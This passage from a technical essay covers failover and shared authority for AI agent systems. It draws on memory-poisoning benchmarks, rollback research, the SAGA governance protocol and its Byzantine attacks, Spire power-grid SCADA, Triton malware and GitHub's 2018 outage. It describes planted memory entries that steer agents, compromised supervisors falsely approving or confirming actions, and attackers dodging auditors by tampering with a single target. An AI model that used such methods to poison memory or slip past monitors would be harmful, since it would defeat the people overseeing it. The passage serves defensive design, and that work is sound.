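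The benchmark *MemSecBench* (2026) plants malicious content in agents' long-term memory. On average, the agents stored and later recalled the content in 76% of cases, and it influenced their decisions in 54%. The tests used ordinary agents, not standbys, but a standby that loads the same memory would presumably face a similar risk.

Searching the record for suspicious text is unlikely to be enough. *memorywire* (2026) tests ways to clean up a memory store containing 30 planted entries. Its score combines how much of the planted material a method removes, how much useful memory survives, and whether the planted material comes back. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Detectors that look for attack phrases and leaked secrets scored only 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements. Tracing each entry's origin and rolling back the bad ones worked much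 better.

The standby could instead start from a state saved before the contamination. After planted text reaches an agent, *ElephantAgent* (2026), a system for protecting an agent's saved context, restores the last state saved before the step that an auditor flagged. It also starts a new record and permanently closes the old one, a form of fencing that prevents anyone from loading the contaminated state again. In ten trials, every recovery returned to a clean state, with a median time of 1.8 seconds.

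Restoring the state was quick because the auditor had already found where the trouble began. Finding that point in a real attack could take days. If the company saves its state every ten minutes and keeps the last 100 copies, it has less than 17 hours of history. If it discovers a compromise two days after it began, every copy could be contaminated.

An attacker may also target the copies. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that backups survived such an attack only when the compromised agent couldn't reach them. Even a successful restoration removed a legitimate update made since the backup.

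### Choosing what to restore

The newest saved state may be the wrong one to resume from even without an attacker. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. The agent saves version A, which passes a required check, and then version B, which fails it. If a tool then breaks, a system that always restores the newest version will restore B, although A is the newest version there is reason to trust.

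Zhang and Liu propose choosing a starting state and the next action together. The evidence must still support reusing the state, and the rules must permit the action from that state. For example, version A may be fine, but if nobody knows whether the last attempt to publish it succeeded, trying again could publish it twice. If no combination of state and action qualifies, the system should stop or ask a person.

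They compared this approach with restoring the newest version in four scripted cases and 20 cases in which a model wrote the documents. The simpler method chose the rejected version all 24 times and restored it exactly. A later step then repaired it and the final document passed its check every time, so someone who looked only at the finished document would have concluded that the recovery had gone well.

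That result matters for failover because engineers are likely to judge a takeover by whether the release eventually works. A release built on a contaminated version could pass all its tests and still contain a backdoor. But the experiment doesn't show that a system can recognise contamination, because Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for which versions were acceptable, so their method chose correctly by design. In this part of the study, they also didn't test an attacker who alters the evidence or the labels on saved versions, such as a compromised supervisor that can mark a contaminated version as approved.

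Another of their experiments suggests how to prevent this. They replaced the client, the program that requests recovery actions during a task, with a hostile version that quietly expanded what a recovery action was permitted to change. The checker accepted the run when it took its copy of the rules from that client, but rejected it when it used a copy saved beforehand where the client couldn't change it. Even then, the rejection came only after the forbidden action had happened. The company should likewise keep its list of approved versions somewhere the primary supervisor can't edit, and check it before the standby acts.

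Going back to 10:00 would also throw away four hours of work, some of it good. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording each task's "footprint", which is everything it reads and writes in the agent's own context and files, the shared plan, and outside systems such as databases. After a failure, the system would discard only the work that depends on the bad data.

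Suppose the bug report misled only the worker that wrote the patch. The company has to discard the test results and the approval because they depend on that patch. It can keep the user manual, which another worker updated without reading the report or the patch. If the orchestrator read the report, the company can keep much less, because any instruction the orchestrator issued afterwards could reflect what it had read. Footprints are therefore more helpful when a worker is compromised than when the orchestrator is.

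The idea also depends on a complete and accurate record. Mraz and colleagues want an ordinary program to keep it, since a language model might leave things out. They haven't built the full system, and their experiments test agents that interfere with one another by accident. In one coding task, agents working in parallel finished about 40% sooner than agents working in sequence, but they broke the code because nobody had tracked which parts depended on which. Once the plan included those dependencies, the code worked, and the parallel agents were still 1.23 times as fast as agents working in sequence.

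Even a good record may not reveal everything that a bad instruction affected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a rollback covers only the affected items that somebody has found. It says that anyone who claims to have recovered a system should list the items they repaired and tested, and the ones they couldn't reach. Agents can also remove too much. In *MemSecBench*, they removed the malicious memory in 86% of the poisoned cases but passed the check for preserving good memory in only 62.5%.

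The company could therefore use different handovers for crashes and suspected compromises. After a crash, the standby should receive the whole log. After a suspected compromise, it could start with only the original task and the company's rules, then check the code repository and the deployment server for changes. This resembles Simplex, where the standby reads the plant's sensors directly. Engineers could use the old log to list the actions that need checking, without giving the standby the old orchestrator's explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be slower, but the old version can keep serving customers in the meantime.

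*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that restoring an agent to an earlier state may also bring back a permission that someone has since revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back. If the company withdrew a worker's access to the deployment server at noon and then restored its agents to their state at 10:00, the worker could get that access back. The company therefore has to keep the record of permissions outside the state it restores.

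## SAGA: sharing out the authority that governs the agents

If a company keeps its record of permissions outside its agents, another component must hold that record and decide which agents can give orders to which. *SAGA*, short for Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), describes a system built around such a component, called the Provider. The Provider registers every agent, certifies its identity and enforces its owner's rules about who may contact the agent.

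A change of orchestrator would also take effect at the Provider. If the software company ran its agents under SAGA, it could replace a compromised orchestrator by blocking it in each worker's rules and admitting the standby. The workers wouldn't have to determine which orchestrator was genuine. But a compromised Provider could confirm both changes without making either of them.

### One contact, step by step

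Before two agents can communicate, their owners have to register. An outside identity service confirms that each owner is a real person, which prevents agents from registering other agents. For each agent, the owner then gives the Provider a contact policy and the public halves of a batch of one-time keys. The agent keeps the secret halves. The policy lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller can have. A rule can cover a single agent or a group, such as every calendar agent at one company, and the most specific matching rule applies.

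When the orchestrator wants to contact the release worker, the two go through these steps:

1. The orchestrator opens an encrypted connection to the Provider.
2. It asks to contact the worker. The Provider checks the worker's policy and the orchestrator's remaining allowance. If both permit the contact, the Provider sends the worker's address, its certificates and one one-time key, and reduces the allowance by one.
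3. The orchestrator checks that the worker's owner signed these details and the key.
4. It connects directly to the worker, and each checks the other's certificate.
5. It sends the worker the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration.
6. The worker checks both. The two agents then compute a shared secret. If the worker's secret number is x and the orchestrator's is y, their public keys are gˣ and gʸ. Each raises the other's public key to the power of its own secret number, and both get gˣʸ. Anyone who sees only the public keys can't feasibly compute this.
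7. The worker creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with the shared secret, and sends it to the orchestrator.
8. The orchestrator attaches the token to each request. The worker checks that the token belongs to the orchestrator and is still valid. When the token runs out, the orchestrator has to go back to the Provider for another key.

The Provider takes no part after step 2, so it doesn't have to handle every message. In tests by Syros and colleagues, the whole procedure added less than 0.6% to the time agents needed for tasks such as scheduling a meeting.

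If the worker's policy allowed the orchestrator five keys and each token covered ten requests, a compromised orchestrator could make at most 50 requests before the worker's owner renewed the allowance. But it would need only one request to deploy a bad version. SAGA limits who may make requests and how often, but it doesn't check what the requests contain. The slides for the *SAGA* conference talk (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) list protection against planted instructions as something the system does not attempt.

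The expiry time also helps fence off the old orchestrator. Blocking it at the Provider stops it from getting new keys, but the worker checks only the token in step 8, so an existing token may keep working until it expires. With ten-minute tokens, the old orchestrator would lose access within ten minutes, even if it didn't cooperate.

### When the Provider is compromised

SAGA's original design assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn who is talking to whom. To protect against crashes, the slides propose running the Provider on 2f + 1 machines with Raft, a protocol in which one machine leads, the others copy its records, and they elect a new leader if it fails. Raft assumes that the leader is honest, so a compromised leader stays in place as long as it keeps working.

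Two of SAGA's designers later studied this weakness with a third researcher. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, divide the Provider into a controller, which handles requests and applies the contact policies, and a database. They found no crash protection in SAGA's published code, so they added it themselves. They then carried out 16 attacks in which part of the Provider was hostile. A compromised Provider could:

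- keep a person out of the system, perhaps permanently, because each person can have only one account
- admit users without checking who they are, so that nobody can trace their agents to a person
- leak email addresses and passwords
- ignore an owner's instruction to change or shut off an agent, while confirming that it had obeyed
- allow contacts that an owner has forbidden
- block contacts that an owner has permitted.

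For failover, the false confirmation is probably the worst of these, because the company would wrongly believe it had cut off its old orchestrator. Replacing the Provider would stop the attack but wouldn't undo all the damage. Owners could re-enter their contact policies, but any leaked passwords would remain exposed. If the Provider had admitted unchecked users, the company would have to verify everyone again or compare its whole register with the identity service's records.

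### Voting, monitoring and auditing

Laws and colleagues propose four variants of SAGA. In SAGA-BFT, replicas vote on every operation. The database and the controller each have a separate group of 3f + 1 replicas, and each group can withstand f compromised members. As in PBFT, voting prevents harm instead of exposing it afterwards, but it can't prevent leaks.

In speed tests, SAGA-BFT handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA. Voting may not account for the whole gap, because the two systems used different database software. Laws and colleagues replicated only the database in these tests because, they say, it accounts for most of the overhead. They expect a voting controller to be harder to build, because it would need custom software. They rely on the proofs behind such voting protocols for SAGA-BFT's safety.

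SAGA-MON keeps the lower-overhead Raft design and adds a monitor run by the cloud operator. The monitor compares each request with the change it causes in the database, and each permission with the contact policy in force at the time. If a request and its change still don't match after a short wait, the monitor raises an alarm. Laws and colleagues set the wait at 100 milliseconds, long enough to avoid nearly all false alarms when the controller and the database are on opposite coasts of the United States. In a test with a hostile controller that tampered with requests at random, the monitor detected every attack after a brief delay.

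The monitor needs a complete record of the traffic and a true copy of the database, and the attacker must not control the monitor. The company must therefore trust one more component, though it is simpler than the Provider. After an alarm, engineers would rebuild the compromised part from a trusted copy. Laws and colleagues switched this step off in their test to count detections over time, so they didn't test the rebuilding.

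SAGA-AUD lets users check the Provider without special access, by making requests whose correct outcome they already know. For example, a user registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the Provider has ignored the revocation. Users can also try to register a user with invalid credentials, and attempt both a forbidden contact and a permitted one.

How quickly this works depends on how often the attacker interferes. If the attacker tampers with a share α of requests, all four checks miss it with probability (1 − α)⁴. With one round of checks every 15 seconds, the expected time to detection is

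15 ÷ (1 − (1 − α)⁴) seconds.

An attacker who tampers with 30% of requests lasts about 20 seconds on average, while one who tampers with 1 request in 10,000 lasts more than ten hours.

The formula assumes that the auditor's requests are as likely to be interfered with as anyone else's. Laws and colleagues therefore advise auditors to behave exactly like ordinary users. That doesn't help much against an attacker with a single target. An attacker who only wants to keep the software company's old orchestrator in place could handle every other request honestly, and the auditor's test agents would never find anything wrong. The monitor would still catch this because it checks every request. The company could also test the block directly by having the blocked orchestrator's account try to contact a worker.

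SAGA-HYB divides users and agents among several separate Providers, called shards. The most sensitive agents go on a shard with voting, and the rest go on shards with monitoring. A compromised shard can affect only its own agents. However, all traffic passes through a router that picks the shard, and the threat model used by Laws and colleagues does not include an attacker who controls the router.

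SAGA estimated the delay for two agents in Europe and Asia with a Provider in the United States. The models themselves took 8 to 34 seconds per task.

| Variant | Compromised replicas it withstands | Effect on harm | Throughput compared with SAGA | Time added to a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA with Raft | None (f crashes among 2f + 1) | None | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-BFT | f of 3f + 1 in each group | Prevents it, except for leaks | About 1% | 2.45 s |
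| SAGA-MON | f of 2f + 1 in each group, if the monitor is honest | Exposes it after a short delay | About 95% | Under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | f of 2f + 1 in each group, if auditors look like ordinary users | Exposes it after a delay that depends on the attacker | About 85% | Under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-HYB, one voting shard in ten | Depends on the shard | Prevents it on one shard, exposes it on the others | Depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average |

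The average for SAGA-HYB is slightly misleading, because agents on the voting shard still wait about as long as they would under SAGA-BFT, while all other agents wait less.

### Joint authority or a standby

A Provider that works by voting needs no takeover. Its replicas share authority, so if one of four is compromised, the other three continue to outvote it. Nobody has to notice the compromise in time, order a switch, transfer the records or fence the old machine. An attacker also gains less from false alarms, because there is no standby to put in charge.

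The company still has to find the compromised replica eventually, since a group of four can tolerate only one. But finding it is far less urgent than replacing a compromised controller in a monitored Provider, which can do harm until someone replaces it. Engineers could take a day to rebuild the replica while the service continued.

A standby, by contrast, adds almost no overhead to each decision. Whether the overhead of voting matters depends on how many decisions there are. By the estimates above, voting adds about 2.1 seconds to each task. If the software company's agents set up 50 contacts a day, they would wait less than two extra minutes in total. A large platform running at its limit of 100,000 requests a minute might manage only 1,000 with voting. Voting therefore looks practical for a small company, but a large platform would have to reserve it for its most sensitive agents, as SAGA-HYB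 does.

Joint authority fails if the attacker controls more than f replicas. Laws and colleagues mention that insiders at cloud companies or attacks through shared hardware could compromise a Provider. Either could affect several replicas at once if they all run in the same cloud. The company would therefore need to keep the replicas apart, as Castro and Liskov advised. The test on a single computer did not reflect this separation. It would also be sensible to keep an offline copy of the register and give a person the power to shut the Provider down.

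### A web of trust instead of a Provider

PANDA, the system in which agents replace crashed teammates, has no Provider. Laws and Nita-Rotaru, who also worked on the SAGA variants, argue that even a replicated Provider "remains logically centralized". Every agent still depends on one authority, however many machines it runs on. They expect that authority to become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. They also point out that when agents belong to many unrelated owners, there may be no authority that all of them trust.

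The bottleneck seems less serious, at least without voting. In their slides, Syros and colleagues report that a Provider split into seven crash-tolerant parts could handle about 270 million agents. The lack of a common authority is harder to solve, because adding machines doesn't make rival companies trust whoever runs them.

PANDA uses a web of trust, an idea from the email encryption program PGP. An existing member checks a newcomer's identity, for example through a personal connection, and signs a certificate covering the newcomer's key, identity and the skills it offers. Agents share these certificates, and each agent trusts every agent it can reach through a chain of at most n certificates. The chain can start from the agent itself or from a founding member. If the software company's orchestrator starts from itself and sets n to 2, it trusts only the agents it has certified and the agents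 that those have certified.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated 1,000 agents that each needed two certificates to join. With n set to 3, agents that started from a founder trusted nearly 70% of the others, while agents that started from themselves trusted nearly 100. More than 99% of the agents they trusted were still running. This is useful evidence that the list stays up to date, but it doesn't show that those agents were honest, and the simulation included no dishonest certifiers.

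A single dishonest certifier could lead the orchestrator to trust many hostile agents. Suppose n is 3 and a compromised agent one step from the orchestrator certifies ten hostile agents, each of which certifies ten more. The orchestrator then trusts all 110. A smaller n limits this but also leaves the orchestrator fewer honest agents to work with.

The web of trust also gives owners much less control than SAGA does. It doesn't require an identity service to check that a real person is behind each agent, and it doesn't limit how many requests each caller can make. Laws and Nita-Rotaru don't describe a way to withdraw a certificate, so if the software company found that its orchestrator was compromised, it would have to persuade every partner's agents to stop trusting the orchestrator. Under SAGA, each worker's owner could block the orchestrator with one change at the Provider.

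A shared Provider suits the software company better than a web of trust, because the company owns all its agents, so they already have a common authority. A web of trust makes more sense between companies that can't agree on who should run the Provider.

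## Spire and Triton: backup and safety systems under attack in industry

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have built Spire, a control system for power grids in which a group of servers share authority by voting. Utilities normally have one control server and perhaps a standby. Professional hackers have tried to break Spire.

Grid operators run their equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. A central server, the SCADA master, collects readings from small controllers next to the breakers and generators and makes control decisions. It also shows operators the state of the grid and relays their commands. Utilities often keep a backup master that can take over if the primary fails, according to Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*.

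A backup master is a reasonable answer to crashes, but Babay (2019) argues in *Spire*, a talk for the power industry, that it isn't enough against an attacker. A cold standby takes time to come online, and a hot standby can end up in charge at the same time as the primary. The master is also the most valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can do damage across the system, while a hijacked field controller has only local effects.

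### Why Spire needs six masters

Spire runs several copies of the master under Prime, the voting protocol that replaces slow leaders. As in PBFT, surviving f compromised copies requires 3f + 1 copies in total, so four copies can survive one compromise. But if the copies are identical, an attacker who finds a way into one can use it on the other three.

Spire therefore builds each copy with a tool called MultiCompiler, which randomly varies the program's internal layout as it compiles the source code. The copies all behave the same way, but an attack that depends on the layout is extremely unlikely to work on two of them.

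A patient attacker could still develop a separate attack for each copy. To prevent this, Spire uses proactive recovery, which *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) introduced for replicated servers. Each time Spire takes a master offline to restore it, it also installs a newly randomised version of the program. Suppose an attacker needs three days to develop an attack on one version. Without renewal, the attacker could control two masters after six days, one more than the group can survive. If Spire installs a new version on every master daily, it replaces each version before the attacker can finish an attack on it.

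A master can't vote during its renewal, so the group needs spare members. Let n be the number of masters, f the number that may be compromised and k the number that may be offline for renewal at once. The group can't wait for more than n − f − k votes. Any two sets of that size share at least

2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k

members. Up to f of these may be compromised and vote both ways, so the two sets must share at least f + 1:

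n − 2f − 2k ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

To tolerate one compromised master while another is in renewal, the group needs six masters and a quorum of four. With five masters, it could wait for no more than three votes. Two sets of three might share only the compromised master, which could then help pass two contradictory decisions.

Tolerating a compromised master adds three to the total, while tolerating an absent one adds only two, because an absent master sends no false messages. Babay and colleagues take this rule from *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues. The system in that paper also lets correct replicas trigger the recovery of a replica they suspect, instead of waiting for its scheduled recovery.

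The same rule covers masters that are absent for other reasons. Babay describes a layout with three masters at each of four sites that can survive one compromise while one whole site is cut off and another master is in renewal. Those four absent masters make k = 4, so the total is 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. In a 30-hour trial, nearly 99.999% of 1.08 million updates arrived within 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for grid control's required response time of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

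A renewed master also needs the current state of the grid, which it normally gets from the other masters. If too many masters lose their state at once, the group can reset and read the breaker positions from the field controllers, something an ordinary replicated database can't do. The archive of past readings can't be recovered this way, because the field controllers hold only current data. Similarly, the software company's deployment server can report which version is live, but probably not why anyone approved it.

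### The 2017 attack

Hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked two systems in an exercise at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory from March 27 to April 7, 2017. One was Spire with four masters. The other was a commercial SCADA system that followed NIST's recommended practices, although SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department programme behind the project, describes it as "otherwise undefended". Babay and colleagues credit the Sandia team with the skill of a national government's hackers.

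The first week went on installation. After that, Spire's developers could watch the attacks but could not intervene.

| Target | Where the attackers started | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | The utility's office network | A few hours | Control of a field controller |
| Commercial system | The control network | Not reported separately | False updates on the operator's screen, with correct ones blocked |
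| Spire | The utility's office network | A couple of hours | No view of the system |
| Spire | The control network | Two days | No disruption |
| Spire | Inside one master, with the source code | The third day | No disruption |

The last phase is the most relevant to compromise, because the organisers gave the attackers access to one of the four masters. Starting with an ordinary user account, the attackers shut down the master's communication software. This had the same effect as a crash, and the other three masters kept running. The attackers then started a modified version of the software, but it could not communicate with the other masters because it lacked Spire's newly added encryption. Their attempts to gain administrator rights failed because the operating system was up to date.

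The organisers then gave the attackers those rights. The attackers concentrated on the network that connects the masters and looked for a way to exploit their position as a trusted member, but they still could not disrupt Spire.

Babay and colleagues don't mention a backup master in their account of the commercial system, so the exercise doesn't show that an ordinary failover failed. A backup might not have helped anyway. The attackers took over the field controller directly and altered the messages between the server and the operator's screen, and neither attack required control of the master.

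### How much one exercise can show

One successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, so the result for the commercial system is solid. Spire's three days without a successful attack are weaker evidence, because Sandia's experts might have caused damage with more time, as Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2018) concede in *Toward an Intrusion-Tolerant Power Grid*. They write that the exercise allotted three days to Spire, a more cautious description than the one in Babay's slides, where the attackers "gave up after several days".

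The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Spire's developers had locked down its network, put the masters' votes on a separate network, and connected the field controller to the rest of the system through a protective computer called a proxy. Babay's slides attribute Spire's protection to the secure network on the first two days and to the voting protocols on the third. The developers think that without the network precautions, the attackers could probably have at least blocked service without attacking the voting. Testing a third system with the same network precautions and an ordinary master would have shown how much the voting added.

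Some parts of Spire got little or no test:

- Automatic renewal was off, since it needs six masters and Spire had four.
- The organisers handed the attackers a master, so they had no successful break-in to repeat on the others. The exercise therefore says little about how well the randomised programs work.
- Babay and colleagues don't report whether the captured master was the leader, or whether the group had to replace its leader during the attack.

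The attackers also worked from another location and had less contact with the developers than in the group's three earlier exercises. Babay and colleagues suspect that closer contact might have led to more attacks on Spire's own protocols.

Even so, this is unusually good evidence about hostile control, because skilled people with administrator rights and the source code chose their own attacks on a replicated supervisor. The masters were conventional programs, though, so no one could have used persuasion to make one take a bad decision.

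Early in 2018, Spire's developers ran the version with six masters and automatic renewal at a disused power plant in Honolulu, where it controlled three real breakers for six days without trouble. Nobody attacked it, so the trial tested only whether the design was practical. Voting evidently didn't make the system too slow, since Power Magazine's *Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA Demonstrated at Power Plant* reports that Spire showed a change in the grid's state within 400 to 500 milliseconds, while the plant's commercial system took 900 milliseconds to a second.

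Such a system is hard to deploy because utilities are reluctant to install anything their vendors won't support. In the 2018 paper, Babay and colleagues describe an earlier project that built Prime into a large vendor's SCADA product, but the vendor decided not to sell the resulting version. The developers therefore suggest starting with the protective proxies and leaving the existing master in place. This would make the network much harder to attack but wouldn't help if somebody compromised the master.

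### When any one device can stop the system

Sandia attacked another version of Spire in 2022, and that version also withstood the attack, according to *Spire*, the project's web page at Johns Hopkins University. This version protects substations, where devices called protective relays measure current and voltage. When a relay detects a danger such as a short circuit, it trips a breaker, which cuts the power before expensive equipment burns out.

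Operators may install several relays for the same job and let each one trip the breaker alone. If one relay breaks, the others will still act, but each added relay also gives an attacker another device to hijack. Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations* that an attacker who controls any one of these relays can cause an unnecessary blackout for many customers.

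Their solution is for the breaker to act only when f + 1 relays agree, so that at least one of them is honest. To trip when there is real danger, the breaker needs f + 1 honest relays even if f compromised ones stay silent and k are in renewal:

n − f − k ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 2f + k + 1.

Tolerating one compromised relay while another is being renewed takes four relays, compared with Spire's six masters. The saving matters because each relay costs tens of thousands of dollars. Four are enough because a breaker is either open or closed and only the latest command counts, so the relays, unlike SCADA masters, don't have to agree on the order of a long series of requests.

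Speed is the harder requirement. The whole process must finish within a quarter of a power cycle, about 4.2 milliseconds. Bommareddy and colleagues report that their system met this limit in a test substation.

An attacker could record genuine votes to open a breaker and send them again a week later. To prevent this, one version of the design has each relay sign its vote together with the current time, and the breaker ignores any vote whose time is more than a millisecond from its own clock. The software company could make its supervisors' approvals expire too, like SAGA's access tokens, though the limit would have to be minutes instead of a millisecond.

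The relay rule suits a supervisor whose only power is to pause releases. If any one of three supervisors can order a pause, one compromised supervisor can stop every release. Requiring two to agree prevents this, and the two honest supervisors can still order a pause if both recognise the danger. Bommareddy and colleagues assume that every correct relay will detect a real danger and that nobody has tampered with the measurements. The first assumption is fair for electric current but much less safe for a backdoor in a patch, which one honest supervisor may notice and another miss.

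### Triton: malware in the safety controllers

Chemical plants have safety controllers that do a similar job to relays, but for a whole industrial process. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers monitor the process and return it to a safe state or shut it down if the readings suggest danger, according to SecurityWeek. They serve much the same purpose as the fallback in Simplex.

In 2017, malware called Triton targeted these controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, a security company that responded to the incident, found that the attacker had gained remote access to the engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the controllers. According to FireEye's account, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), the attacker then used the workstation to try to reprogram the controllers. Some of them entered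 a "failed safe state", which automatically shut down the process, and the owner began an investigation.

The attacker probably shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage, according to a FireEye assessment made with moderate confidence and quoted by Security Affairs. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, which summarises the same investigation, adds that the attacker already had access to the ordinary control system and could have shut the plant down from there. FireEye concluded that the attacker also attacked the safety controllers in order to do as much damage as possible.

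That conclusion makes sense. An attacker with only the ordinary controls could push the process towards danger, but the safety controllers would shut it down. An attacker with only the safety controllers could cause shutdowns, or disable the protection and wait for an accident. With both, an attacker could create the danger and prevent the shutdown.

Someone who hijacks a supervisor that can only stop a system could cause needless stops, but Triton shows that they may also want to prevent a necessary one, which is harder to notice. A safety controller that wrongly stops a plant causes an investigation the same day, while one that can no longer stop it looks normal until there is an emergency. The software company would have to test its emergency stop regularly, for example by submitting a harmless patch that the supervisor should block.

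### What triple redundancy protects against

Triconex controllers are triply redundant, which means that three processors run the same program and vote on the result. For illustration, suppose each processor has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and nobody repairs it. The chance that two or more fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The redundancy makes the vote about 30 times less likely to fail than a single processor. But if an attacker has a 1% chance of getting a malicious program onto the controller, and the same program goes to all three processors, the chance of a wrong decision is still 1%, because all three would vote for the same wrong answer.

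Redundancy can still expose a clumsy attack. If an attempt to change the program leaves the processors with different code, they may disagree, and a well-designed controller then goes to its safe state. This would be consistent with FireEye's finding that the controllers initiated the shutdown. It is not a reliable defense, because a more careful attacker could load matching code.

Randomised programs like Spire's would not have solved the problem either. They protect against attacks that depend on a program's internal layout, but an attacker at the engineering workstation can install a new program through the official route, which has to work on every processor whatever its layout.

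The plant needed better isolation between its safety system and everything the attacker had already reached. Complete isolation is difficult because engineers sometimes have to change the safety program, but access to the ordinary controls shouldn't also give access to the safety controls. Engineers could keep the safety workstation on its own network with its own passwords, and the safety controller could accept a new program only after someone standing beside it turns a key. Spire similarly connects a field controller to its proxy with a single cable, so nobody elsewhere on the network can send the controller commands directly.

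Attackers may have much more time than Sandia's team had. In April 2019, FireEye reported that the group behind Triton had entered a second industrial facility. A memo by CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, says the intruders had allegedly been in the facility's networks for almost a year before they gained access to the safety workstation. Help Net Security's *TRITON attackers detected at another critical infrastructure facility* adds that the group seems to have been active since at least 2014, so other plants may have undetected infections.

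### Protecting the company's supervisors

At the software company, the counterpart of the engineering workstation might be one administrator's laptop that can change the instructions of both supervisors. An attacker who controls the laptop could instruct both to approve everything, without having to mislead either one, and failing over from the primary to the standby would not help. The company could use a separate administrator account for each supervisor, held by a different engineer. The agents should not have access to either account.

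Diversity is harder to achieve with LLMs. MultiCompiler changes a program's layout without changing its behaviour, so Spire's masters still agree. A misleading bug report works through the model's behaviour, so compiling the software differently wouldn't protect two supervisors that run the same model and read the same report.

Renewal is easier, because the company could restart each supervisor every night with its original instructions and an empty memory, as long as it also kept unreviewed text out of whatever the supervisor loads when it starts.

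An attacker can also target the clean copy used for renewal. Suppose the company has six supervisors, can survive one compromise and renews one supervisor each day. If an attacker alters the clean copy, each renewal installs a compromised supervisor, and within two days the attacker has more supervisors than the vote can withstand. The company could prevent this by keeping a fingerprint of the approved copy offline and checking the copy against it before every renewal.

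## GitHub 2018 and AWS 2025: takeovers that failed without an attacker

Handing over control can cause serious damage even when nobody is attacking. In October 2018, a 43-second network fault led GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to move its databases to the other side of the United States, and the service took more than 24 hours to recover. In October 2025, a delay exposed a bug that caused redundant software at AWS to delete the network addresses of a database that much of Amazon's cloud depends on. Both cases are evidence about faults and errors, not hostile control.

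### How GitHub ended up with two sets of data

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC. Each database had a primary, the one server that accepts changes, in an East Coast data center. Other servers, called replicas, copied those changes. GitHub's failover software, Orchestrator (unrelated to AI agents), ran in the East Coast data center, a West Coast data center and an East Coast public cloud. A majority of its machines had to agree before it could switch to a new primary.

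At 22:52 on October 21, maintenance work on failing optical equipment disconnected the East Coast data center from GitHub's network hub. The machines at the other two sites formed a quorum and promoted West Coast replicas to primaries. When the connection came back 43 seconds later, GitHub's applications began sending changes to the West Coast.

By then, the East Coast databases held several seconds of changes that had never reached the West, and the West was accepting changes that the East didn't have. The quorum had determined who could order the switch, but it couldn't stop the old primaries because it couldn't reach them.

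GitHub had described this danger four months earlier in *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, 2018). It had abandoned a method in which the old primary had to give up its address before the new one could take it, because a broken server may not answer such a request. The new design did not depend on the old primary's response. Instead, the proxies that pass requests to the databases dropped their connections to it. But applications inside an isolated data center could still write to the primary there, and GitHub was working on a way for such a data center to shut down its own primary.

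A primary also waited up to half a second for a replica to confirm each change, but only a replica in the same data center. A change could therefore survive the loss of a server and still be missing on the other coast. Slides from a 2019 USENIX conference suggest that proxies and this kind of confirmation, both of which GitHub had, might help against split-brain.

### Why switching back took a day

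| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:52 | The connection breaks, and the software promotes the West Coast databases |
| 23:02 | Engineers find the databases in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:19 | They pause some services to protect the data |
| 00:05 | They start planning to restore the East Coast databases from backups |
| 06:51 | Several databases are restored, but larger ones are not |
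| 11:12 | All the primaries are back on the East Coast |
| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up |
| 23:03 | GitHub finishes the backlog of postponed work |

The first switch was quick because the West Coast replicas were already running. GitHub's failovers normally took 10 to 13 seconds. To switch back, GitHub needed an East Coast database with all the changes from both sides, and it didn't have one. Returning to the old primaries without one would have discarded the West Coast's changes, which soon covered nearly 40 minutes.

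The East Coast servers couldn't just copy those changes either, because they had conflicting changes of their own. For example, both sides might have given the same number to two different bug reports. Staying on the West Coast servers left the service unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast had to reach across the country for most database calls.

GitHub kept the West Coast data, rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups, and then copied over the newer changes. The backups were several terabytes, so this took hours. Engineers tested the restore procedure every day but had never used it to rebuild an entire group of database servers. At 06:51 they expected to finish in about two hours. Then users in Europe and America started their workday and added new changes, and the replicas took until 16:24 to catch up.

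Only a small number of changes had been stranded on the East Coast, and one of the busiest groups of servers had 954. GitHub saved the stranded changes separately and began working out which it could merge automatically and which it would need to ask users about. It reported that no user data was ultimately lost, though it had not finished this work when it published the analysis.

Waiting one minute before moving databases across the country would have avoided the incident, because the connection would have come back first. The wait would also have added a minute without writes whenever a data center really failed. The incident lasted 1,451 minutes, so even if a degraded minute is only a tenth as bad as a minute without writes, the wait is worthwhile if at least one in about 150 such takeovers would go this badly. But a 61-second break would have caused the same trouble, so waiting doesn't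 replace fencing.

The failover software had done what its configuration allowed. GitHub decided to bar it from promoting primaries in another region.

### How Amazon deleted the plan it was using

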